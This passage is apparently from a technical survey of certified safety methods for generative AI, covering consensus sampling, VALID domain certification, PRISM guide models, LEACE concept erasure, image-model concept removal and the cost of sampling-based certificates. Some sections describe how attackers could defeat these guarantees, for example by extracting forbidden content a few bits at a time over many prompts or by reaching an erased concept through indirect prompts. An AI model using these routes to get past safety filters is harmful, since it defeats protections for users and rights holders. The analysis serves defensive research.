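*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the method to several models when nobody knows which are safe. The program draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. After *R* rejections it returns nothing. For every prompt and every set of forbidden outputs, the chance of returning a forbidden output is at most *R* times the average chance for the *s* safest models. For example, if two of three models each leak 0.1%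 of the time, then with *s* = 2 and *R* = 4 the system leaks at most 0.4% of the time. But it often returns nothing when the safe models disagree, and the overlap between separately trained language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer.

### VALID, step by step

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a method that keeps a chatbot within a permitted subject, such as medicine. VALID uses a strong language model L and a small guide model G trained from scratch on permitted text alone. Hiding the prompt from G turns the relative bound into an absolute one.

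1. Draw an answer *y* from L for the prompt *x*.
2. Count its tokens, N, and calculate L(y | x) and G(y), the probability that G would write the same text with no prompt.
3. Return *y* if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN.
4. Otherwise, draw again. After T failed attempts, decline to answer.

Let M(y | x) be the probability that this procedure returns *y*. If *y* fails the test in step 3, the procedure never returns it, so M(y | x) = 0. If *y* passes, then L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y). Each round returns *y* with a probability of at most L(y | x), and there are at most T rounds, so in both cases

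M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The right-hand side of the bound does not depend on the prompt, so the bound covers jailbreaks nobody has invented yet and even embeddings an attacker sets directly, as long as the attacker cannot switch the test off. If a prompt makes L very likely to write a forbidden text, the text fails the test. Emde and colleagues point out that a successful attacker has to make the text less likely under L until it passes.

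An atomic certificate is a bound on a single text. A domain certificate is a bound ε that holds for every text in a forbidden set F, so the largest atomic bound among those texts determines ε.

Take a forbidden text of 50 tokens, and suppose that G gives each token a probability of 0.01. Then G(y) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and with k = 4 and T = 1,

M(y | x) ≤ 2²⁰⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁰

Each token multiplies the bound by 2⁴ × 0.01 = 0.16, so short texts get much less protection. For a five-token text with the same probabilities, such as a name or a password, the bound is about 1 in 10,000.

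### From one text to a topic

An attacker who wants dangerous instructions rarely cares about the exact wording. To cover the whole topic, the auditor has to add up the bounds for every acceptable wording. If there are 10⁴⁰ wordings like the one above, the sum is 1.6, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. About six usable choices at each of the 50 positions are enough to produce that many wordings.

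The system can actually give out the instructions every time while every atomic certificate remains true. Suppose a prompt makes L choose evenly among the 10⁴⁰ wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under L, which is below the limit of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so VALID accepts them all. Such a prompt would have to produce extremely varied answers, but the certificate does not rule it out.

Emde and colleagues call the summed bound intractable, so they define the domain certificate by its largest term. Nobody can list all of F either, so they calculate the certificate for a finite collection of off-topic texts. In their example, a company handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer from the collection per year, and they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. At 315 million requests a year, that limits each text in the collection to an average of 0.3 appearances. But if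 the collection holds 1,000 texts, the certificate allows an average of up to 315 off-topic answers a year from the collection, and it sets no limit on texts outside it.

An auditor could bound a whole topic by giving each answer a fixed total allowance of K bits, whatever its length. Adding up the inequality over F then gives

M(F | x) ≤ 2ᴷ · T · G(F)

Here G(F) is the probability that the guide model, running alone, writes anything forbidden. Because G has no prompt, G(F) is a single number, which she can bound by random sampling. If none of about 300,000 samples is forbidden, she can conclude with 95% confidence that G(F) is at most 10⁻⁵. With K = 10 and T = 1, the leakage probability is then at most about 1% for every prompt.

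But the same inequality also limits the answers that users want. If good answers to some question make up one in a million of the guide model's outputs, the system can return a good answer at most 0.1% of the time. For the system to be both useful and safe, each permitted kind of answer must be far more common in the guide model's output than all forbidden content together. A chatbot with a few standard replies might meet this condition, but a general assistant could not.

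### Tests of VALID

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set *k* so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts. In all three tests, 95% of the off-topic samples then had an atomic bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

In the medical test, L was Llama 3 8B, and G was a 184-million-weight model trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from the PubMedQA collection. For a typical off-topic text, the bound was 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that L gave it under an ordinary prompt. Achieving a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ on the collected off-topic texts meant wrongly rejecting 15% of permitted answers.

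Certification lowered the score on the PubMedQA benchmark from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct if L chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score therefore depends on how VALID treats reference answers, which may differ from the answers L would write.

Because G's output does not depend on the prompt, VALID cannot detect an answer that is wrong only in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, where "once a year" is a sensible answer about how often to file a tax return but a terrible one about how often to shower. G gives the answer the same probability in both cases. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

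Ignoring the prompt also helps when a user pastes in a forbidden text and asks for a copy, because G(y) stays low and VALID rejects the answer. Few other methods can give a low bound for such a prompt.

### Letting the guide model read the prompt

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use a guide model that does read the prompt. They combine a strong model, which may have memorised copyrighted books, with a safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the program mixes the two models' probabilities:

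mixed probability ∝ safe^w · strong^(1 − w)

For each token, the program chooses the smallest weight *w* that keeps the mixture's divergence from the safe model within a budget. Tokens on which the two models agree use little of the budget, and the program saves the rest for later tokens. The token budgets add up to at most K, which guarantees that the divergence for the whole answer is at most K.

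The team trained the safe model, TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion weights, on 169.5 billion tokens. Pairing it with Llama 3.1 70B added an inference overhead of only about 10%. In tests on passages from 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one across six pairs of models.

The main version of the guarantee limits the average of log₂(p/safe) over the model's answers, whereas near access-freeness in the form above limits its largest value. An average leaves room for rare but complete leaks. It implies only that

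p(E | x) ≤ (K + 1) / log₂(1 / safe(E | x))

If the safe model would reproduce a passage with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and K is 50 bits, the bound is still 5.1%. He and colleagues also prove a version for the largest value, which gives a stronger bound.

A guide model trained on openly licensed text would not be suitable for every concept, because some of the content to be removed, such as Van Gogh's paintings and a good deal of chemistry, is in the public domain.

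### Starting from a pretrained guide model

A guide model trained from scratch on a narrow subject has a poor command of language. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B. Its method, PRISM, fine-tunes this model on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones so that it rates the medical answers higher.

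They tried four ways of doing this. PRISM-GA uses gradient ascent to lower the probability of the off-topic texts, and PRISM-BC turns the guide model into a classifier that gives each answer a single score. PRISM-NPO and PRISM-DPO also limit how far the guide model may move from its starting point. The table shows the certified PubMedQA scores, compared with 72.5% without a certificate.

| Guide model | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
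|---|---|---|
| VALID | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-DPO | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-NPO | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

VALID scores far lower here than in its own paper, probably because the collection of off-topic texts is different. A single text with a high G(y) can force a stricter threshold for every answer. On real chatbot conversations not used in training, VALID had to reject more than half of the permitted answers to achieve any meaningful bound, while PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC could keep false rejections below 20%.

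PRISM's guide model, G, has almost certainly seen forbidden content, both in its original training and among the off-topic examples. The proof still holds because it does not depend on G's training. G does not even need to be a probability distribution, because any rule that assigns a number to each text gives a valid bound on that text.

But this also makes a low bound easy to obtain for a listed text. A blocklist that rejects exact copies of the listed texts has a bound of zero for each of them under every prompt, but it fails as soon as L changes a word. The certificate is useful only if G also stays low for forbidden texts that nobody listed.

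There is reason to expect a guide model trained without the content to give forbidden answers a low probability in any wording, because it is unlikely to write out a detailed procedure by accident. With PRISM, this expectation depends on fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the Llama guide model caught only 20% of off-topic answers in one test. PRISM-GA's guide model is itself an edited model, because gradient ascent is also a method of concept removal. Users cannot prompt it, but they can search for forbidden answers to which it still gives a high probability.

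An auditor can partly settle the matter by measurement. PRISM-GA's guide model defines a probability distribution over texts, so she can sample from it and bound G(F), whatever the guide saw in training. She can't do this with PRISM-BC, because its scores do not add up to 1. PRISM-BC is better understood as a detector for the model's answers, and apparently a good one. Zhang and colleagues tested it by reversing correct medical answers and having a language model write convincing explanations for the reversed versions. PRISM-BC rated a false answer as more suspicious than a true one 92% of the time, compared with 80% for VALID.

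### Copying that the definition allows

Verbatim copying can survive near access-freeness, as Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves with two constructions.

The first relies on the division by Z(x). A training method could store each work under a description of its ideas and return the work whenever a prompt matches that description. After the data is split, only one model holds a given work. For the matching prompt, q₁ might return the work with probability 1 and q₂ with probability 10⁻³⁰. Since q₁ gives every other output probability zero, the minimum is also zero for those outputs, and after division by Z(x) the combined model returns the work every time.

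This does not contradict the theorem, because *k* for that prompt is about 100 bits. But a small *k* on ordinary prompts does not rule out such a prompt. A system that can decline to answer avoids the problem. With s = 1 and R = 4, consensus sampling would return the work with probability at most 4 × 10⁻³⁰.

The second construction works even when *k* is small for every prompt. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1. A model with an allowance of one bit may then give either answer with certainty, because that only doubles the answer's probability from 1/2 to 1. It can answer the prompt "bit number 5,000" with the true 5,000th bit of its training data. A user who asks for every bit in turn recovers all the data, even though each answer satisfies the definition.

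For concept removal, this means someone could obtain a hazardous procedure in small pieces. The allowances add up over a conversation, and VALID's are large. With k = 4, VALID allows 200 bits for a single 50-token answer. Consensus sampling limits the leakage from an unsafe model to at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or 2.3 bits for R = 4, but Kalai and colleagues also warn that leaks accumulate over repeated requests.

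Cohen proposes a different standard, named after the clean room in which engineers recreate a product from its specifications without seeing the original. If a user would copy a particular work with probability at most β when using a model trained without it, the standard requires that the same user copies any protected work with probability at most κ when using the real model. It covers everything the user does, including long series of prompts.

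Differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example, can meet this standard with κ of roughly e^ε · N · β, where N is the number of protected works the training data gives access to and ε is the privacy parameter. The proof requires that no protected work contributes to more than one training example. The result does not carry over to concept removal, because a concept such as nudity or an artist's style appears in many examples. The standard also protects only blameless users, who are unlikely to copy by accident, and does not cover people who are trying to extract the content.

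### What an image version would need

An image version of VALID would need the probability that the guide model produces a given picture. For a diffusion model, this is very hard to compute because it means adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of denoising steps that could end in that picture. Vyas and colleagues instead compare the probabilities that the models give to the sequence that actually occurred. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, each model's probability for the next unfinished picture is easy to calculate, and the log ratios add up over the steps. A bound on sequences also holds for the final pictures. The method would not work with the many common samplers that add no fresh noise.

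Vyas and colleagues added copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10 until the copies made up about 2% of the training data. They split the data in half, with the copies of each picture in a different half, and trained one model on each half and a third on all the data. They then generated pictures with the third model and rejected any for which the log ratio of the third model's probability to either other model's exceeded 500 bits. This removed 3.5% of the generated pictures, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy.

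An allowance of 500 bits can be enough for exact copies. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a particular CIFAR-10 picture with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound on the probability of copying it is still below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. The same allowance is useless for a concept, because many different pictures show the same concept. Even if the safe model produced something in Van Gogh's style only once in a billion pictures, the allowance could be at most 23 bits to keep the bound within 1%.

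Generators that build pictures from tokens make the calculation easier, because the probability of a picture is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on one of them, Janus-Pro-7B. They combined two ordinary sources of pictures with a third that hid a credit card number in each picture. With R = 4, the system returned an ordinary picture for all 30 prompts. But both ordinary sources were the same model, so their probabilities matched exactly. The probabilities of separately trained models would differ, and an average difference of 0.1 bits per token adds up to 50 bits over 500 tokens, which multiplies the bound by about 10¹⁵.

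The developer would also need a guide model trained without any pictures of the concept, which means finding every such picture in the training data, labelled or not. Someone would then have to measure how often the guide model still produces the concept by combining parts.

If the guide model ignores the prompt, random sampling can provide that measurement, but the system could then draw only subjects that are much more common in the guide model's output than the forbidden concept. This would exclude most specific requests. A guide model that reads the prompt can support those requests, but the auditor then needs a bound on the guide model's own leakage for every prompt.

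## How completely a concept can be erased, and what is lost with it

A guide model limits what the main model can pass on, but the main model still contains the concept. Other researchers try to remove the concept from the model's representations, such as embeddings, and to prove that none of it remains there. Representations are the lists of numbers that a network computes between input and output.

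### A proof against linear classifiers

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from a large set of representations X, each with a label C that is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Their method, which has the same name as the paper, changes the representations until none of the numbers in them correlates with the label:

Cov(Xᵢ, C) = 0 for every number Xᵢ

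If a share *q* of the representations has the concept, this covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference between the average Xᵢ of representations with the concept and that of representations without it. The condition therefore means that the two groups have the same average representation.

A linear classifier computes a score w · x + b. The average score depends only on the average representation, so after the change it is the same for both groups. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear score can then predict the label with a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression. This is because scores that vary around the same average in both groups give an average loss at least as high as using that average for every input.

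LEACE calculates the new representation directly:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and the formula subtracts what P keeps. A yes-or-no concept has only one such direction. Among all formulas of the form Ax + b that meet the condition, this one changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance.

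Erasing a concept can cause little loss of other information. In a test on short biographies, LEACE removed gender from the representations of BERT, an older language model. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than guessing, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasing a concept does much more damage when the model relies on it. One experiment used LEACE to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. For Pythia 12B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their frequency alone. Removing the same number of random directions raised the error only to 0.63.

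### What a nonlinear reader can recover

Suppose a representation has two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the concept is present when they differ. This pattern is called XOR ("exclusive or").

| x₁ | x₂ | Concept present | relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | 2 |

Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the covariance between the features and the concept is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression can do no better than assign every case a probability of 50%. But a network with two ReLU units recovers the concept perfectly.

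Even a linear rule can beat guessing here, since "present if x₁ − x₂ is above 1" is right in three of the four cases. The theorem still holds, because it covers only convex losses and the share of correct answers is not one. But its guarantee is narrower than the claim in the paper's summary that no linear classifier can still detect the concept.

LEACE's theorem covers only linear classifiers. The layers after the erased one in a generator are nonlinear, so the theorem does not limit the leakage probability. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

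The guarantee also holds only for the data used to calculate the formula, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. On that data, a newly trained linear classifier scores exactly at chance by construction, so an auditor needs fresh data to learn anything from the test.

He, Li and colleagues also prove that erasure conflicts with keeping anything that tends to occur together with the concept. Suppose a developer wants to remove horses and keep racetracks. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations of prompts with and without a racetrack, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of racetrack prompts among those with and without a horse. If horses are linearly hidden both among the racetrack prompts and among the rest, the averages for prompts with and without a horse differ by

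(π₁ − π₀) · (m₁ − m₀)

LEACE's condition makes this zero. Since racetracks are more common with horses, π₁ and π₀ differ, so m₁ must equal m₀. Linear classifiers can then no longer find the racetracks either. The developer has to accept that loss or leave horses detectable among racetrack prompts. He, Li and colleagues observed the second outcome in chest X-rays. After LEACE removed information about whether a chest tube was present, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

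### The limit for every possible reader

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets a stricter standard. Erasure is perfect if the erased representation Y and the label C have zero mutual information, I(Y; C) = 0. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another, so at zero no classifier of any kind can do better than guess. The paper proves that the information Y keeps about the original representation X is then limited to

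I(Y; X) ≤ H(X | C)

where H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows only whether the concept is present. Y reveals nothing about C, so whatever it reveals about X must concern differences within the two groups.

For example, it takes 2 bits to tell apart four equally likely prompts: "a village by Van Gogh", "a portrait by Van Gogh", "a village" and "a portrait". An eraser that gives both villages one representation and both portraits another keeps the 1 bit for subject and loses the 1 bit for style, which is the least that perfect erasure can lose here. Under the paper's assumptions, the unavoidable loss for a yes-or-no concept is never more than 1 bit, so in principle perfect erasure need not lose much information.

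But the two groups must match for the loss to be that small. If villages made up 90% of the Van Gogh prompts and half of the others, the eraser would have to scramble some subjects to hide the difference. The proof also assumes a finite set of representations, none of which belongs to both groups, and the method needs to know how probable each one is. The paper estimates these probabilities for real embeddings, so the result is no longer exact. In the paper's tests on artificial data, LEACE kept much of the original information but also much about the concept, while two nonlinear methods removed the concept along with most of the other information.

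If erasure were perfect, a generator that received only Y would draw a Van Gogh equally often whether or not the prompt asked for one, and an auditor could bound that rate by random sampling. The rate would still be an average, so a few prompts could still leak. Concept removal does not require perfect erasure, however. A model that answers every request for a Van Gogh with a blank picture never leaks, even though the blank reveals what the user asked for.

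### What TRACE's theorems cover

Some removal methods for image generators come with theorems of their own. Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, gives a condition for what the paper calls perfect erasure. The denoiser's attention layers use two matrices, W_K and W_V, to turn each token's embedding into the keys and values from which the picture takes its content. Let e_w be the embedding of the concept's token and e_u that of a neutral one. If every attention layer satisfies

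W_K e_w = W_K e_u and W_V e_w = W_V e_u

then, according to the theorem, the edited model treats any prompt containing the concept's token as the original model would treat the same prompt with the neutral token in its place.

Besides the stated condition, this conclusion requires the keys and values of all other tokens to stay the same, but TRACE's update shifts them. If a token's embedding is as long as e_w and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it, the token's key moves by half the difference between the neutral key and the concept's key. The text encoder also mixes tokens, so in "a Van Gogh painting of a village" the embeddings of the later words can also carry the style. Carter mentions earlier work that found concepts hidden in other tokens this way, but the theorem equates only one pair of embeddings.

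Even a correct version would cover only prompts that name the concept, and it would not eliminate leakage from those prompts. The original model may still generate a Van Gogh from "swirling stars over a village by" followed by a neutral token.

A second theorem bounds the side effects on other prompts by L · ‖Δθ‖, where L is a Lipschitz constant and ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change in the weights. The theorem gives no value for L and excludes prompts with related words, where side effects are most likely.

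In practice, TRACE does not meet the condition of its theorem, because it scales the update down and then fine-tunes additional weights. In a test with 400 prompts known to produce sexual or violent pictures, NudeNet found nudity in 2% of TRACE's results, compared with 15% for ESD. This is a good result, but it is a measurement like any other attack success rate, and the theorem does not support it.

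### A claimed limit on every method

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that any method that removes a concept thoroughly must disturb related ones. For a prompt *p*, Φ(p) is the output (activation) of one of the denoiser's attention layers halfway through the run, averaged over the positions in the picture. A concept's region is the set of all points within a radius ρ of Φ(p) for at least one prompt *p* whose picture shows the concept. The overlap κ is the share, by volume, of the region of the concept being removed that also belongs to some other concept's region.

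Suppose that the edited model has a leakage probability of at most ε for every possible prompt. Let γ be the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. The theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L limits how much the chance of drawing a concept can change per unit of distance between activations. The proof has three steps:

1. A prompt that always produced a horse may now do so at most ε of the time. Its chance falls by at least 1 − ε, so its activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L.
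2. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to donkeys, ponies and other concepts, so the edit moves their activations too.
3. If a share κ of the prompts for other concepts moves by at least (1 − ε)/L, the average over all of them is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

### Thirteen methods compared

The team tested thirteen removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five targets: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. A classifier gave each picture one of 65 labels. The next table shows how often prompts that named the target no longer produced it, and how often the model still drew related concepts correctly, compared with the original model. Both figures are average percentages.

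| Method | Target removed | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| EDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| SAeUron (without castles) | 78.4 | 59.0 |

No method averaged both above 90 on the first measure and above 80 on the second, although TRUST came within four points. On castles alone, SEOT scored 98.0 and 98.2, and AdvUnlearn scored 100 and 83.1. The damage was mostly to related concepts, and all methods except STEREO kept more than 85% of unrelated ones, such as cactuses.

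Wang and colleagues also tested indirect prompts, which leave out the target's name. They built these prompts from words that often accompany the target in picture captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for horses. The original model drew the target for 58.7% of these prompts. After removal, the rate was 27.6% for SAeUron, 24.5% for SEOT, 3.5% for STEREO and 0.5% for SLD.

A model can still produce an erased concept from indirect prompts, even when it rarely does so from prompts that name the concept. After AdvUnlearn removed horses from a model, 2.5% of prompts that named a horse still produced one, compared with 23% of indirect prompts. A certificate for small changes to "a photo of a horse" would cover few, if any, of the indirect prompts.

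The scores for related concepts are harder to interpret, because many of these concepts fall under the target itself. The five for dogs are puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers. STEREO scored only 1.8% on them, which counts as severe damage here but is what a developer who wants no dogs would want. The reverse happened with snakes, one of five targets the team added later. ESD scored 97.9 on removal and 81.3 on related concepts, so the model seldom drew a snake when asked for a "snake" but still drew cobras, pythons and other snakes 81% as often as before.

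Erasing "castle" gives better evidence of unwanted damage, because related concepts such as palaces and cathedrals are not castles. STEREO kept 32% of the related concepts, while the other five methods with published results for castles kept 68% to 98%. Much of the loss therefore came from STEREO's approach and was avoidable.

### Does damage grow with overlap?

Nobody can calculate κ directly, so the team estimated it from 50 prompts per concept. The estimate is the share of the target's activations that have a related concept's activation within the typical distance between two of the target's own activations. It was 0.27 for castles, 0.77 for cats, 0.81 for horses, 0.82 for bears and 0.89 for dogs. STEREO's score for related concepts fell in the same order, from 32.0 for castles to 1.8 for dogs.

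The five added targets show a much weaker trend. As the estimated overlap rose from 0.37 for snakes to 0.83 for cars, the average score of four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. The estimate also depends on the step at which the team measures it. For castles, it was 0.77 at step 10 of 50 but 0.27 at step 25.

Erasing a concept may remove more of the related concepts in newer generators. ESD removed dogs about equally well from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, with scores of 75 and 78, but it kept 94% of the related concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 36% in FLUX. The team could not meaningfully estimate κ for FLUX.

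### Gaps in the proof

Step 2 does not follow from step 1. An activation has to move only if its prompt produced a horse before the edit. A donkey prompt did not, so its activation need not move, however close it is to a horse prompt's activation. The proof extends the minimum displacement to the enlarged region "by continuity", but prompts are separate texts, and an edit can treat two of them differently even if their activations are close.

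One counterexample is a hypothetical system that checks each prompt before drawing. If the original model would produce a horse from the prompt with probability above ε, the system replaces the prompt with "an empty field". Otherwise, it leaves the prompt unchanged. No prompt then produces a horse with probability above ε, provided that "an empty field" does not. If prompts for other concepts produce horses with probability at most ε in the original model, their activations do not change, so γ is zero for any κ.

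This system meets the assumption about L whenever the original model does, because everything it draws comes from the original model. It also moves every prompt that always produced a horse by at least (1 − ε)/L. Nobody could build such a perfect check, but Wang and colleagues present the theorem as valid for any removal mechanism. At most, the theorem applies to edits that move neighbouring activations together.

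Step 3 has a separate problem. κ is a share of the target's region, but the average in step 3 depends on the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap. Wang and colleagues assume that the second share is at least as large as the first. But their list of labels has 64 concepts besides "dogs", and only ten of these are dogs or similar animals. Even if every prompt for those ten fell in the overlap, the share would be 16%, not 89%.

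The estimate of κ counts a dog activation as overlapping if another concept's activation lies within one radius. That does not measure shared volume either, because in 1,000 dimensions, roughly the number these activations have, two balls whose centres are one radius apart share less than 10⁻⁶² of their volume.

Finally, a large γ does not prove that the pictures get worse. L sets only an upper limit on how much the pictures can change when an activation moves a given distance, so the activation for a donkey could move a long way and still produce a good picture of a donkey.

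### Checking the numbers

To measure L, the team compared pairs of prompts in the unedited model and found that the chance of drawing a concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. STEREO's model drew dogs for 1% of the indirect prompts. Taking that as ε, the theorem's minimum for dogs is

0.89 × 0.99 / 0.174 ≈ 5.1

The team reports a displacement of 257 for concepts related to dogs, about 50 times the theorem's minimum of 5.1, but the two numbers have different units. The team measured L on activations from the denoiser's middle layer, averaged over all positions in the picture. The 257 comes from a later layer and treats every position separately. If 256 positions all moved by the same amount in the same direction, treating them separately would by itself make the distance 16 times as large. If they moved in different directions, the factor would be larger. The ratio of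 257 to 5.1 therefore does not show how close the theorem's minimum is to the displacement seen in practice.

The paper gives displacements in matching units for horses. STEREO moved related concepts by about 9.0 and unrelated ones by 2.1. With an ε of 7.5%, STEREO's rate on indirect horse prompts, the theorem's minimum for γ, the average displacement of all other concepts, is 4.3. The related concepts moved about twice that far, but if the ten horse-like labels moved by 9.0 and the other 54 by 2.1, the average would be 3.2, below the supposed minimum.

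This rough estimate does not refute the theorem, because the values used for ε and L are probably too low. The 7.5% is an average over 195 prompts, whereas ε must hold for the worst prompt anyone could write. The 0.174 is the steepest change the team found, not a proven Lipschitz constant, and it comes only from the unedited model. Raising either value would lower the minimum, which reaches zero at ε = 1.

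Wang and colleagues also calculate the value of L at which STEREO would exactly meet the bound. They get between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets and take this agreement as support for the theorem. But they combine displacements from the later layer with overlaps from the middle one. With their own overlap estimates for the later layer, 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats, the same calculation gives L values of 0.0050 and 0.0015, which do not agree.

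The measurements still give a developer good reason to test related concepts along with the target. The developer should first decide which of them belong to the target concept and should disappear with it. Certified methods need the same check, since VALID also lost accuracy on permitted questions as its bound became stricter. There is little evidence about many of the concepts that developers most want to remove. Wang and colleagues' ten targets were all kinds of object, animal or plant, and they did not test artistic styles, people's identities or harmful content. Their results therefore do not show, for example, how much of Gauguin's style a model would lose if Van Gogh's were erased.

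## What certification costs as models and concept lists grow

Certification also takes computing time. Depending on the method, the developer runs the computation once for each concept, once for each prompt covered, or on every user request.

| Method | Once per concept | Once per prompt covered | Every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 24,540 pictures | Nothing | Nothing |
| Noise on the embedding | Nothing | 4,603 pictures | Almost nothing |
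| Erase-and-check, 20 tokens at the end | Training the filter | 1 run of the filter | 21 runs of the filter |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | Measuring how attacks decline | Nothing | 10 answers |
| VALID | Nothing, if the guide model never saw the concept | Nothing | Up to T answers, each scored by the guide |

Random sampling and embedding noise require measurements on the generator, so the developer has to repeat those measurements whenever the generator's weights change. Updating the main model doesn't affect the proofs for erase-and-check and VALID. VALID's bound, 2^(kN) · T · G(y), depends on the guide model G but not on the main model.

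### Two sampling laws

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed to measure any average to within a margin ε, with a chance of error δ:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Fewer samples are enough if none of them leaks. The chance that *n* runs all stay clean when the true rate is *p* is about e^(−pn), so to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below *p*, an auditor needs

n ≈ ln(100) / p ≈ 4.6 / p

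Halving the margin quadruples the first number, while halving the rate only doubles the second.

| Margin or rate | Samples for that margin | Clean samples for that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,026 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 230 million | 46,050 |
| One a year at 10 requests per second | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.45 billion |

The last row uses the company imagined by Emde and colleagues, which can tolerate one failure in a year's 315 million requests. To show that it meets this target, the company would need to test about 1.45 billion requests, 4.6 times its annual traffic, without a failure. If one request failed, it would need to test 2.1 billion. Even in the test without failures, a detector with one false alarm per million answers would flag about 1,450 harmless answers, and people would have to check them all.

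VALID can prove a bound of 10⁻⁹ or less without a billion samples because it uses the probabilities that the models calculate. This can take just one pass of the guide model over a listed text, but the bound applies only to that exact text.

### A list of 1,000 concepts

Suppose a company wants a sampling certificate for each of 1,000 artists and celebrities, and its image generator takes 50 steps per picture. Mansi and colleagues used 24,540 pictures per concept, with 12,270 to measure leakage and another 12,270 to measure the picture detector's errors.

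They report 25 minutes per concept on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor released in 2020. That is about 0.06 seconds per picture, but their models took only four steps and used no guidance. Fifty steps with guidance require 100 passes through the denoiser instead of four, so a reasonable assumption for a model of similar size is 1.5 seconds per picture. The company's bill is then

24,540 × 1.5 seconds ≈ 10.2 hours per concept, or about 10,200 hours for the list

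Certifying the list would take one processor 14 months, or 100 processors just over four days. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per processor, that costs about $20,000. Repeating it after every monthly update would cost about $245,000 a year.

Labelling may cost more than computing. The 12,270 pictures used to check the detector need correct labels. If a person takes five seconds over each, labelling takes 17 hours per concept and 17,000 hours for the whole list. At $20 an hour, that is about $340,000, or 17 times the cost of the computing. Taking the labels from the prompts would save this money, but many would be wrong after a successful edit, because a prompt that names Van Gogh would no longer produce a picture in his style.

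Some improvements take little extra work. If the company has 99% confidence in each of the 1,000 bounds, up to ten could be false on average. To be 99% confident in all of them at once, it needs 2.25 times as many pictures. It could also generate each picture from a different prompt, instead of reusing 600 prompts, so that the certificate would cover new prompts of the same kind. This requires no extra pictures, and a language model can write the prompts.

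Reducing the margin of error on each picture measurement from 1.5 percentage points to 0.15 would take 100 times as much computation, or about a million processor-hours.

Processor time also depends on how the list grows. Each edit changes the weights, so all the earlier concepts must be tested again whenever one is added. Building a list of 1,000 concepts one at a time would take 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 certificates, or 5.1 million processor-hours, while adding 100 at a time would take 5,500 certificates, or 56,000 processor-hours.

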